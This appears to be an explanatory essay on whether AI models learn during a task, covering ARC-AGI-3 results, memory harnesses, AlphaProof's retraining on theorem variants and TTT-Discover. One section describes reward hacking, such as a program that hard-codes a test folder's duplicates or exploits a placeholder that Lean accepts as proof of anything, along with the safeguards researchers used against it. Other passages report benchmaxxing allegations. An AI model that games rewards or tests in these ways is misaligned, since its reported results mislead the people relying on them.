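Models that reason at length before answering did no better. The researchers tested OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 on a second game, in which players try to identify the one whose secret word is different. When each model used a strategy it had come up with itself, o1's win rate fell from 30% to 20% and R1's fell from 25% to zero. A strategy written by a person raised o1's win rate to 40%, so o1 could apparently use a good strategy but not come up with one.

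### A game without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 games built by the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit. Unlike in Twenty Questions, the player has to discover the rules and the goal. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help. A language model gets the grid as text, and the prompt is little more than "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win."

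The games test whether a player can explore to find out what the controls do, build a model of how the game works, work out the goal, and plan how to reach it. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols so that players could rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers also checked that a program pressing buttons at random for a million steps would not beat any level after the first, so a solver that learns nothing from its attempts has little chance.

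To test people on the games, the foundation paid members of the public $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session in San Francisco, plus $5 for each game they solved. They got no instructions either. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished every level. Successful attempts took a median of about eight minutes. The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that each game can be solved by some ordinary people, though a typical person doesn't solve them all.

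The score depends on how few actions a player takes. For each level a model finishes,

level score = min(1.15, h ÷ a)²,

where a is the number of actions the model took and h is roughly the median number among people who finished that level. The 1.15 limits how much a model can gain by beating people. An unfinished level scores 0. Level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on.

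Suppose a game has five levels, and h is 10 for each of them. A model finishes level 1 in 10 actions, level 2 in 20 and level 3 in 40, then gets stuck. Its level scores are 1, 0.25, 0.0625, 0 and 0. The weights add up to 15, so

game score = (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.0625) ÷ 15 ≈ 11%.

If it had finished the same three levels in 10 actions each, it would have scored 6 ÷ 15, or 40%. A game score can't exceed the weighted share of levels finished, so a model can't make up for an unfinished hard level by finishing the easy ones quickly. The overall score is the average over all games.

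The score counts only actions that affect the game, and a model can reason for any length of time before each one. The score therefore measures how much experience a solver needs, not how much computation it uses. In official tests, a model's run ends once it reaches five times the human action count for a level.

A model that finished only the first level of every five-level game at human pace would score about 7%. When the foundation released the games in March 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had the best official score, 0.50%.

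### How GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 went wrong

The next models did no better. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% on the semi-private set, 55 unpublished games that the ARC Prize Foundation uses to test commercial models. The foundation's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines why, using 160 replays of the two models playing public games and their written reasoning. AI coding tools compared the reasoning with a correct strategy for each game, and a person checked the findings.

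Most often, the models identified what an action did but didn't work out what it was for. In the game cd82, Opus had identified by its sixth action that one button rotated a container and another dipped it in paint. But it never worked out that the goal was to reproduce the pattern in the top left corner by rotating and dipping the container, and it scored 0%.

The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 took ls20, which depends on key combinations, for the Atari game Breakout because of a superficial resemblance, and it wasted its actions testing that theory. Qwen and OLMo made a similar mistake on the bandit problem when they kept choosing an option because its label was "Highest".

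Beating a level could also teach a model the wrong thing. Opus solved the first level of ka59 in 37 actions despite falsely believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required it to match shapes and push them, but Opus decided that it should click on each target to fill it, and never recovered. Opus could see that it had won the first level, but not which of its actions were responsible. Shah's method deals with the same difficulty in failed runs, whereas here it arose from a success.

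According to ARC Prize, Opus tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it, while GPT-5.5 considered more theories, sometimes including the right one, without committing to any. In the game ar25, for example, GPT-5.5 correctly described how one object mirrored another, then went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. The comparison isn't quite fair because GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in the standard test, so ARC Prize had to use a separate run set up to make the model explain itself.

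### What GPT-5.6 Sol could not remember

OpenAI suspected that low scores like these were partly due to the harness around the model. It tested this on its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and published the results in July as *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

The official harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and ideas behind them, so it had to work out the game again before each move. The harness also removed the oldest messages once the context exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 squares, so even at one character per square the context could hold at most about 42 grids.

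OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the reasoning in the context and using compaction, which replaces a long history with a shorter version that keeps what matters. The model's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimates from the foundation's records of people playing that the average human tester scored 48%.

OpenAI ran this test on its own model and had an interest in the result. The foundation also doesn't accept scores on the public games as a measure of progress, because these games are easier and developers can prepare for them. These objections apply more to the 38.3% score than to the improvement, since the same model played the same games in both cases. Its score nearly tripled, with no change to its weights, because it could remember more of what it had thought and seen. OpenAI doesn't give separate scores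 for the two settings, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

The result suggests that forgetting may explain some of the failures in the replays. GPT-5.5 kept reconsidering what kind of game it was playing, as one might expect of a player that forgets its reasoning after every move. Forgetting is a less likely explanation for Opus's failure on ka59, because Opus failed there by keeping a wrong theory.

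The foundation used such a simple harness because it wanted to treat all models alike and had seen how much a harness designed by people could help a model. Researchers at Duke University built one that let a model run code to search the record of its own actions. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that with this harness, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The foundation argues that a high score achieved with such a harness partly reflects the intelligence of the people who built it. That objection is weaker for OpenAI's two settings, which give the model no hints about the games.

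### GPT-6 Astra passes the human baseline

In September 2026 the foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with two harnesses, and reported the results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction in long games. The table gives each run's score and its total cost, rounded to the nearest $100, at six levels of reasoning effort.

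| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

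The headline score was 99.9%, but a draft sent to journalists before the launch gave 98.6%, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, saw this and other changed figures as signs of "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning a test with slightly different settings in search of the highest score. The foundation's table lists both scores, for different amounts of reasoning. Choosing the best of six settings does make the model look better, but the effect here is small, since the worst setting still scored 96.7%.

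With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline is the median among people who finished the level, so it leaves out those who gave up or ran out of time. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has learned how a game works, it generally needs about as few actions as people do. ARC Prize had expected models to need much more exploration than people, even when they succeeded.

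Astra cost much more per game than the human testers. The 99.9% run cost about $340 per game and the 62.7% run about $475, while the foundation paid its testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Better memory made Astra both more successful and cheaper to run. On games it solved with both harnesses at the same reasoning setting, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter.

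The notes Astra wrote for itself show some of what it learned. It developed a compact notation for each game, recording where objects were, what the controls did and what it planned to do next. In s5i5, a game with coloured mechanisms of adjustable length, one plan reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stand for colours. Another note lists where to click on the grid for each operation. The foundation had seen other models develop similar notations, but their notes were less precise.

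In a separate test, Astra could also write and run programs. On tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program to find its way around, then added one for combat and another to model the patrols. A further program compared its predictions with what happened in the game. On ka59, this kind of check might have exposed Opus's false belief about clicking before the second level. The human testers didn't even have a notepad, so Astra's results on this test can't be compared directly with theirs.

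Astra wrote down rules that nobody had told it and used them to win. This is learning in the broad sense used so far, and it goes well beyond remembering a fact such as a user's favourite colour. It is less clear whether Astra formed new concepts. The mechanisms in s5i5 have lengths and can rotate, and Astra already had the concepts of length and rotation. It had to work out how they combined in an unfamiliar device, which seems easier than inventing a concept like Cook's redefined pigeons.

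### Where Astra kept what it learned

Neither the Standard harness nor the Provider Adapter changes Astra's weights, so anything Astra learned about a game had to be in its context or in the hidden reasoning preserved for it. The Standard harness deletes part of this stored information, and the resulting drop in score shows how much that part mattered. With maximum reasoning, Astra scored 62.7% using its own notes under the Standard harness and 98.6% under the Provider Adapter, which keeps the hidden reasoning and compacts long histories.

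So Astra apparently learned a good deal that it didn't put in its notes. Lee's comparison with an office run by weekly temps predicts such a loss. But the gap doesn't show that the missing knowledge was impossible to write down. OpenAI describes its models' private reasoning as messages that normally stay in the conversation history, so much of what Astra lost may have been text that it didn't copy into its notes. OpenAI also trains its models with this reasoning kept, which may have given Astra little practice at writing notes for a reader who has forgotten everything else. The foundation can't check what the reasoning contains because it is hidden.

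With the Standard harness, Astra oddly scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low reasoning. The foundation doesn't explain why, but it may be because a model that can't reason privately does more of its reasoning in its visible replies, which the harness keeps.

If the model did no private reasoning at that setting, the Provider Adapter had little to preserve. Yet the adapter raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from how it handles the history of the game. Checking this would require testing preserved reasoning and compaction separately.

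A model with fixed weights learned to play nearly all of these games, and having better records of its own experience made a large difference. This is strong evidence that a model can learn without changing its weights on problems that take a person a few minutes.

### Practice on similar games

Astra wasn't the only one to score highly. By 20 November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The list omits which harness produced each score, so the Standard harness may still be difficult for some of these models.

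Other models remained far behind. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 2.55% on the games, despite scoring 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, two earlier sets of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few given examples. This suggests that being good at inferring rules from given examples doesn't guarantee that a model can learn what it needs to know by acting, although its harness may also have held it back.

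The best scores on the semi-private games rose quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.78% in early July 2026, which is not comparable with its scores on the public games. Two weeks later, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 30.2% for Anthropic's new model. This was the first big jump, and Anthropic had developed Opus 5 after the format of the games became public. The Decoder points out that Anthropic could have trained the model on similar puzzles, but found no evidence of training on the test games themselves. On Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 only tied with Kimi K3 and Fable 5.

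The foundation believes that training on similar material had already distorted results on its earlier puzzles. Those puzzles use numbers to stand for colours, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think matched the numbers to the correct colours in its reasoning although the prompt didn't explain the code. A developer could also have a model generate and solve millions of similar puzzles, then train it on the solutions. The foundation deliberately made the new private games different from the public ones. This makes it harder to prepare for the test, but developers can still train a model on a wide range of other games.

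If Astra had a lot of such practice, it would have had less to learn during the test. Like Laskin's transformer in the dark room, it might have known the common possibilities from training and only had to work out which ones it was facing. It would still have learned each game while playing, but the result would be weaker evidence of how it would cope with something very different. A better test would use kinds of games that first appeared after its training finished.

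The foundation also runs a competition that excludes commercial models such as GPT and Claude. Entrants must publish their code, and their systems can't use the internet during the evaluation (ARC Prize, 2026). The foundation is due to announce the results on 4 December 2026.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) describes the leading entries at the end of June but gives no scores. The winning entry, from the research group Tufa Labs, used a small open model that wrote and ran Python code. It continually discarded the oldest messages so that the game could continue. The team found that hand-designed tools made the model play worse. The second-placed system included a simple way of learning from failure. If clicking on one type of object never had any effect, a rule stopped the system from clicking on that type for the rest of the level. Like a clause recorded by a SAT solver,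 the rule prevented a group of later failures.

### Minutes of play and a clear result

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at Astra's launch that people might later say artificial general intelligence (AGI) was created around the time of this model. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It considers Astra a major advance but is "not claiming that it is AGI". It had already said when it released the games that even a near-perfect score would not prove AGI.

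Its main reason is that the games are deterministic and closed. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, so a player who has seen the effect once can rely on it. There is always a solution, and the game shows when the player has finished a level. In the protein experiments, by contrast, a model could test only a tiny share of the variants and could not know whether a much better one was among the rest.

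The games are also short. A person typically needs about eight minutes to solve one, and has to remember what they learn only until the final level. Newman worked on his olympiad problem for many hours, and Byrnes's sealed data centre would run for a century. A model that can keep track of one game may still struggle to retain what matters from months of work, most of which would no longer fit in its context.

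## What happens when a model is retrained on the problem it is solving?

For each problem it solved from the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof spent two to three days practising on variations of that problem, which changed the weights of the network searching for the proof. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) explains how this works and compares AlphaProof's results with and without it.

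### Practising on variants of a theorem

AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a proof assistant. Each step of a Lean proof is a command, called a tactic, that changes what is left to prove. A neural network reads what is left, suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. A search program tries the suggested tactics, concentrating on the most promising ones, and Lean rejects any invalid step. Before the olympiad, AlphaProof had been trained on about 80 million Lean statements, which a language model had translated from ordinary mathematical problems.

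On most problems, AlphaProof searches for a proof with its weights fixed. When a long search fails, it can switch to retraining. A Gemini model first writes variants of the theorem, guided by examples of how to vary a problem. It may simplify the theorem, generalise it, look for an analogous statement or propose a lemma, an intermediate result that could help with the proof. Another program makes small, systematic changes to the assumptions and the conclusion. Promising variants become starting points for more, and up to 15 rounds of this produce hundreds of thousands of variants of a single theorem.

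AlphaProof can also learn from false variants, because it tries to disprove variants as well as prove them, and Lean checks disproofs as strictly as proofs. For Newman's sequence problem, one false variant might be his own mistaken guess that 1 always ends up as the most frequent number.

AlphaProof then trains a copy of its network on the variants and the original theorem. According to the supplement by Hubert and colleagues, it starts with a limit of 125 search steps per attempt and doubles the limit after each failure. It trains more often on variants that it solves only some of the time. Whenever Lean accepts a proof or a disproof, a training program adjusts the weights to make the network more likely to suggest the tactics that worked. Training ends once AlphaProof proves the original theorem.

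The training program discards AlphaProof's failed attempts, so they never change its weights, though they do affect how long it searches and what it practises next. A clause-learning SAT solver, by contrast, records the reason for each failure. AlphaProof can't learn directly from a theorem it has never proved or disproved, so it needs variants easy enough for it to solve some of them.

### How much the practice added

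Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on 258 past olympiad problems, leaving out geometry, and on 189 problems from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates. The table shows the share of problems AlphaProof solved with different amounts of computing. A TPU day is one day of work by one TPU, a Google chip for running neural networks.

| Method and computing per problem | Olympiad | Putnam |
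|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Retraining, 50 TPU days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Retraining, 500 TPU days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

AlphaProof solved about 15 percentage points more of the olympiad problems with 500 TPU days of retraining than with a 12-hour search. But the retraining used a thousand times as much computing, and the table doesn't include a search that used the same amount.

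A rough estimate suggests that a search using 500 TPU days might have come close to matching retraining. Increasing search time 360-fold, from 2 minutes to 12 hours, raised the olympiad score by 10.5 points, or about 4 points for every tenfold increase. If search had kept improving at that rate, it would have reached about 56% with 500 TPU days, against 58.3% for retraining. The same calculation for the Putnam problems gives 53%, against 56.1%. Gains may well shrink as searches get longer, in which case retraining deserves more credit, but these figures can't show how much more.

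Retraining also helped far more in some subjects than in others. Hubert and colleagues report that it raised the algebra score on the olympiad problems from 53.1% to 72.6%, but the combinatorics score only from 13.5% to 20.3%. On the 20 Putnam geometry problems, AlphaProof solved about one fewer with retraining than with a 12-hour search.

AlphaProof had the same weakness at the 2024 olympiad. Experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. When a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini supplied 500 guesses, and on two of the problems AlphaProof quickly disproved at least 98% of the wrong guesses. It then used retraining to solve both algebra problems and the number theory problem, including problem 6, which only five contestants solved. It failed on the two combinatorics problems, including Newman's problem 3. With the help of a separate geometry program,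 it scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof spent far longer on each problem it solved than the nine hours contestants had for all six.

Hubert and colleagues point out that these competitions draw on a known set of mathematical concepts, while research has to keep adding new ones. They leave open how well practice on variants would work in research. Some variants are proposed lemmas, but a lemma usually states something new about existing concepts, whereas Cook's short pigeonhole proof needed a new definition.

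### Training for one good answer

Lean only accepts or rejects a proof. Many practical problems have a score instead, such as a program's running time, so even a mediocre attempt gives some guidance. Yuksekgonul and colleagues designed their method, TTT-Discover, for these problems. It trains the model on the model's own attempts at the actual problem, so it doesn't need variants.

The method keeps a buffer of solutions, which at first contains only an empty or crude one. It then goes through these steps 50 times:

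1. Choose starting solutions from the buffer, one for each of eight groups of attempts.
2. Have the model write 64 attempts in each group, or 512 in all.
3. Run and score the attempts. Any attempt that breaks the rules of the problem scores 0.
4. Add the best new solutions to the buffer.
5. Use all 512 scores to adjust the weights once.

At the end, the user takes the best solution found.

To choose starting solutions, the method gives each solution in the buffer a priority of

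Q + c × P × √(1 + T) ÷ (1 + n).

Q is the best score that any attempt starting from this solution has reached, or the solution's own score if the method hasn't yet started from it. Q uses the best result instead of the average because a solution that leads to 63 failures and one record is a good starting point. P is larger for solutions that rank higher in the buffer. T counts all the starts so far, and n counts the starts from this solution or its descendants. c sets the size of the second term, which is a bonus for rarely tried solutions, much like the one in the UCB algorithm for choosing among slot machines.

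The weight update follows the same principle. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model to raise its average reward, which makes sense for a chatbot that should answer well every time. Suppose the reward is 1 divided by the running time. A model that always writes a program that runs in 2,000 microseconds earns five times the average reward of a model that fails nine times out of ten and otherwise writes a program that runs in 1,000 microseconds. Yet someone who needs a single fast program would be much better off with the second model.

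TTT-Discover therefore gives an attempt with reward r the weight

w = e^(βr) ÷ (average of e^(βr) over its group).

Training makes an attempt more likely if its weight w is above 1 and less likely if it is below 1. The number β sets how strongly the method favours the best attempts. For four attempts with β = 10, the table compares each attempt's push, w − 1, with its push in simple reinforcement learning, which is the reward minus the average reward.

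| Reward | Weight w | Push in TTT-Discover | Push when maximising the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.003 | −1.00 | −0.43 |
| 1.0 | 0.43 | −0.57 | +0.08 |
| 1.0 | 0.43 | −0.57 | +0.08 |
| 1.2 | 3.15 | +2.15 | +0.28 |

Training the model to maximise its average score would make both attempts that scored 1.0 more likely, although they are above average only because one attempt scored so badly. TTT-Discover makes only the best attempt more likely and the rest less likely.

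A fixed β would give the attempts nearly equal weights late in a run, when they are all good and differ very little. The method sets β separately for each group, so that the weights are about as concentrated as if half the attempts shared all the weight equally. In the example, β is about 9.7. In a group of 64, several good attempts can have a weight above 1. If all the differences between rewards shrink by the same factor, the weights don't change, so a tiny improvement near the end can count as much as a large one at the beginning.

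The update includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. It changes only a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights.

### Records and near misses

Paul Erdős posed one of the test problems in 1955. The task is to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two sets of equal size, A and B, so that when every number in B is subtracted from every number in A, the most common difference occurs as few times as possible. With the numbers from 1 to 4, putting 1 and 4 in A gives four distinct differences, so each occurs once. Putting 1 and 2 in A is worse, because −2 occurs twice.

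As n grows, the smallest possible count divided by n approaches a constant that nobody knows exactly. Before anyone applied AI systems to the problem, mathematicians had shown that the constant lies between 0.379005 and 0.380927. A better way of splitting the numbers lowers the upper bound.

The table compares TTT-Discover with earlier records and with 25,600 independent attempts by the same model, gpt-oss-120b. In the autocorrelation problems, the goal is also to find better bounds on unknown constants. TriMul is a calculation in the protein-structure program AlphaFold, and the table gives its running time in microseconds on an Nvidia H100 chip.

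| Problem | Best human | Best earlier AI | Best-of-25,600 | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős overlap (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation (lower is better) | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation (higher is better) | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| TriMul (lower is better) | 1,371 | none | 5,390 | 1,161 |
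| Fishing-net contest (higher is better) | 566,997 | 558,026 | 554,171 | 567,062 |

The earlier AI record on the Erdős problem belonged to AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which fixed-weight models improve programs using earlier attempts placed in their context. AlphaEvolve had lowered the bound by 0.000003, and TTT-Discover lowered it by another 0.000048, or 16 times as much. But best-of-25,600 also beat AlphaEvolve, by 0.000018, without any training between attempts. So making many attempts with this model was enough to get more than a third of TTT-Discover's improvement. Each attempt was itself a search, since the model wrote a program that could run for up to ten minutes looking for a good split.

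Learning made a much bigger difference on TriMul, where the best program from the independent attempts took more than four times as long to run as TTT-Discover's. TTT-Discover's best program for an older chip, the A100, was also twice as fast as the best human entry, although training used only H100 timings. The competition's organisers described its strategy as similar to the best human one but better executed. It merged more operations into single steps, which reduces the movement of data in and out of memory. This was an improvement but probably not a new concept.

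Some of the other successes were narrow or relied on outside help. In the contest to design a fishing net on a map, TTT-Discover beat the best human score by about 0.01%, starting from another AI system's program that would have placed fifth. TTT-Discover set no record on three tasks. AlphaEvolve's result on the second autocorrelation problem remained the best, TTT-Discover only matched the known solutions for packing circles into a square, and its programs for a second GPU task, MLA-Decode, were no faster than the best human entry.

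ThetaEvolve is a closer comparison to TTT-Discover than AlphaEvolve is, because it also retrains its model during the task. It set the earlier record on the first autocorrelation problem by refining AlphaEvolve's solution. Without that solution to start from, ThetaEvolve reached 1.50681 with a small model. TTT-Discover reached a better result, 1.50525, in fewer attempts and with a reportedly weaker version of that model. Yuksekgonul and colleagues attribute the difference to how they weight attempts and choose starting solutions.

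### Retraining or reusing solutions?

Unlike best-of-N, TTT-Discover builds on earlier solutions and changes the model's weights. To separate the effects of these two differences, Yuksekgonul and colleagues reran TriMul with parts of the method switched off. They used their own timer, so the numbers differ slightly from the official ones above.

| Builds on earlier solutions? | Changes the weights? | Best running time (microseconds) |
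|---|---|---|
| No | No | 5,352 |
| No | Yes, favouring the best attempts | 5,274 |
| Yes | No | 2,061 |
| Yes | Yes, maximising the average | 1,986 |
| Yes | Yes, favouring the best attempts | 1,203 |

Retraining alone barely helped. Reusing solutions alone cut the running time by more than 60%, and adding retraining cut the remaining time by 42%, which was enough to beat the best human entry. The kind of retraining also mattered a lot, since retraining to maximise the average saved less than 4%.

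A plausible explanation is that a model starting from scratch has to write the entire program in one attempt, so even its best attempts are poor and it learns little from them. With reuse, each attempt only has to improve a program that already works. The figures seem to come from one run of each version, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

This experiment doesn't show that notes are inadequate, because the fixed-weight version could see an earlier solution but had no record of the model's other attempts or why they had failed. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also tested OpenEvolve, an open version of AlphaEvolve that puts more of this history into the context, but its prompts grew so long that many attempts ran out of room. The context held about 32,000 tokens, far fewer than current models offer.

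Even with that handicap, OpenEvolve nearly matched TTT-Discover on one task, removing noise from measurements of gene activity in single cells. On one of the two test datasets, Best-of-25,600 scored 0.62, the best existing method 0.64, OpenEvolve 0.70 and TTT-Discover 0.71. On this task, then, a model with fixed weights could achieve nearly all the improvement, as long as it could build on its earlier work.

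### Training without a reliable checker

TTT-Discover needs a score that rises gradually as solutions improve, and AlphaProof needs Lean to check its proofs. Yuksekgonul and colleagues consider problems without such scores the most important direction for future work. Other researchers have tried several substitutes for these scores.

Some problems come with their own training examples. The older ARC puzzles, for instance, include input grids with their correct outputs, whereas olympiad problems include nothing similar. In 2024, Akyürek and colleagues made altered copies of the ARC examples and trained the model on them before it answered. Rotating an input and its output together often gives another valid example. This method works without a checker for the final answer because the examples are known to be correct.

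In *TTRL* (Zuo et al., 2025), a model answers each question many times, and the training program treats the most common answer as correct. Suppose the model answers a question 100 times, giving 12 in 40 attempts, 15 in 30, and various other answers in the rest. Every attempt that ended in 12 earns a reward, so the model gives 12 more often, which makes 12 more likely to be the most common answer in the next round. Accuracy on this question rises from 40% towards 100% if 12 is right, but falls from 30% towards zero if 15 is right. In the second case, the model still looks more reliable because its answers become more consistent.

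Training this way on a single question is unlikely to do better than taking the original model's most common answer. Training on many questions, as Zuo and colleagues do with a whole test set, can do better if learning from some questions improves the answers to others. But voting works poorly on a problem that the model almost always gets wrong, because the right answer will rarely win.

A system can also practise on other problems whose answers it can check. *Learning on the Job* (Hübotter et al., 2025) studies "test-time curricula", in which the model practises on problems from an existing training set that resemble the target. AlphaProof similarly practises on variants of the target that Gemini writes. The rewards are reliable because the answers can be checked, but a model could become very good at these problems without getting any closer to solving the target.

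In *No Time Like the Present*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) retrained AI agents without any reward while the agents did household tasks in a text game called ALFWorld or fixed faults in real software. Every five steps, a training program adjusted the agent's weights to make it better at predicting some recent text. Depending on the version, that text was the agent's latest reasoning and action, the latest response from its surroundings, or a summary of its progress so far.

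A stuck agent keeps writing the same things, and training on them makes it even more likely to repeat them. Wang and colleagues found that repetition rose early in failed runs, so they gave less weight to text the agent had already trained on. If a three-token phrase had occurred f times in earlier updates, its tokens counted 1 ÷ (1 + f) as much as new ones, with a minimum of 5%. For example, a phrase that had occurred three times counted a quarter as much.

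Training Qwen3.5-9B on its own reasoning and actions raised its success rate on the household tasks from 50.7% to 53.1%, and to 55.7% with the correction for repetition. The larger Qwen3.5-27B gained little on these tasks but improved from 57.8% to 62.7% on the software faults. Wang and colleagues conclude that the training mainly helps agents keep using their existing abilities throughout a long task, and doesn't teach them new ones.

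The researchers also tested written notes against weight changes directly. When the agent had its progress summaries as text in its context, it succeeded on 49.3% of the household tasks, slightly less often than without them. When the training program used the same kind of summary to change the weights, the agent succeeded on 54.3%. This is the most direct evidence so far that changing the weights can do something that notes don't. However, the agent already had the growing record of its own steps in its context, so the summaries may have added little except length. The model was also small. GPT-6 Astra improved far more on its games when its harness preserved its reasoning and history, with no weight changes.

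### When the reward is wrong

Training reinforces any attempt that earns a reward, even for the wrong reason. In the duplicate-photo example, a program that contained a list of the duplicates in the test folder would beat every program that actually looked for them, but it would be useless on any other disk.

With best-of-N, the user can delete such a program and take the runner-up. With retraining, the first attempt that uses the trick gets a large weight, so the model becomes more likely to use it again. The program also goes into the buffer, where it is likely to be picked as a starting solution. After a few rounds, most attempts may use the trick, and deleting one would then no longer help because the model has learned to write programs like it.

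Measurement errors can have a similar effect. If the attempt that scored 1.2 in the earlier example did so only because of a faulty timer, the update would push the model towards a program no better than the others. A method that favours extreme scores is especially vulnerable to such errors.

Both projects had safeguards against false results. When AlphaProof checks a single step, it temporarily fills the unfinished parts of the proof with a placeholder that Lean accepts as proof of anything. A network that learned to use this placeholder could "prove" any statement, so Hubert and colleagues restricted access to it. A final check also confirms that the finished proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared each GPU program's output with that of a reference program, timed the best candidates again, and asked outside experts to review the results.

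It isn't always clear whether a solution is good or just exploits the reward. The fast TriMul program stores some numbers with lower precision. The rules allowed this, but the organisers warned that it could cause numerical problems in full-scale use. Yuksekgonul and colleagues say the steps TTT-Discover added for the single-cell data "directly optimize the benchmark metric". They caution that a better score doesn't guarantee better biology. Eric Sun of MIT, who reviewed the result, also wanted to see tests on tasks that matter to biologists.

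### How much practice a machine needs

Machines that retrain still need far more practice than people do. Players of the Virtual Tools game needed a handful of attempts per level, and Newman solved his problem within hours. TTT-Discover made 25,600 attempts at one problem. At an average of 16,000 tokens per attempt, that is about 410 million tokens, the length of more than 5,000 novels. A person who spent ten minutes on each of 200,000 variants of a theorem would need about 17 years of full-time work.

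The comparison slightly favors people, because setting a record is much harder than finishing a game level and the earlier record holders had years of experience. But the models also had a great deal of earlier training, so this is unlikely to explain a gap of several thousandfold.

Part of the reason is that the training program learns little from each attempt. A mathematician whose proof fails can often find the faulty step and keep the rest. TTT-Discover reduces each attempt to a single score and uses it to make everything the model wrote in that attempt more or less likely, including reasoning that had nothing to do with the result. It can separate the useful parts from the useless ones only by comparing many attempts. AlphaProof's training is more precise because a finished proof shows which tactics worked, but AlphaProof learns nothing from a proof that was nearly right.

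The amount of learning is also modest. TTT-Discover adjusts its weights just 50 times per run, whereas the network in Byrnes's Breakout example learned over a million steps. Fifty adjustments were enough to make a capable model much better at writing one kind of program, but that is far from building a new field of knowledge. Nor is the training meant to accumulate from one problem to the next. TTT-Discover is meant to find one solution, AlphaProof trains a specialist copy for its target, and Wang and colleagues reset their agent's adapter after every task.

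## Can a model keep what it learned for the next problem?

Newman solved his olympiad problem partly with habits he had presumably formed on earlier problems. TTT-Discover carries nothing comparable over to the next problem, because the user has no further need for the retrained model and the next search starts from the original weights. One good answer is enough to solve a problem, but a model has become more capable only if what it learned also helps with different problems.

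Keeping the retrained model might not help with the next problem. Fifty updates that favour one kind of GPU program could help with similar programs, do nothing for proofs and make the model worse at writing letters. A model grows more capable only if what it learned transfers to new problems and it keeps its older abilities.

### Patel's saxophone student

Patel (2025), the podcaster who later interviewed Amodei, argued in an essay that language models can't replace most office workers largely because they don't improve on the job. He had spent over a hundred hours getting models to tidy up transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays. He rated them 5 out of 10 at these tasks, and adjusting their instructions didn't raise that rating. His human editors became extremely good by noticing many small things for themselves.

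Patel compared the situation to an odd way of teaching the saxophone. A student plays until the first mistake and is sent away, while the teacher writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. No set of notes, however good, would produce a saxophonist. Patel thought that if AI progress stopped in 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person. He expected such an AI to have an enormous effect, because its copies could pool what they learned in every job.

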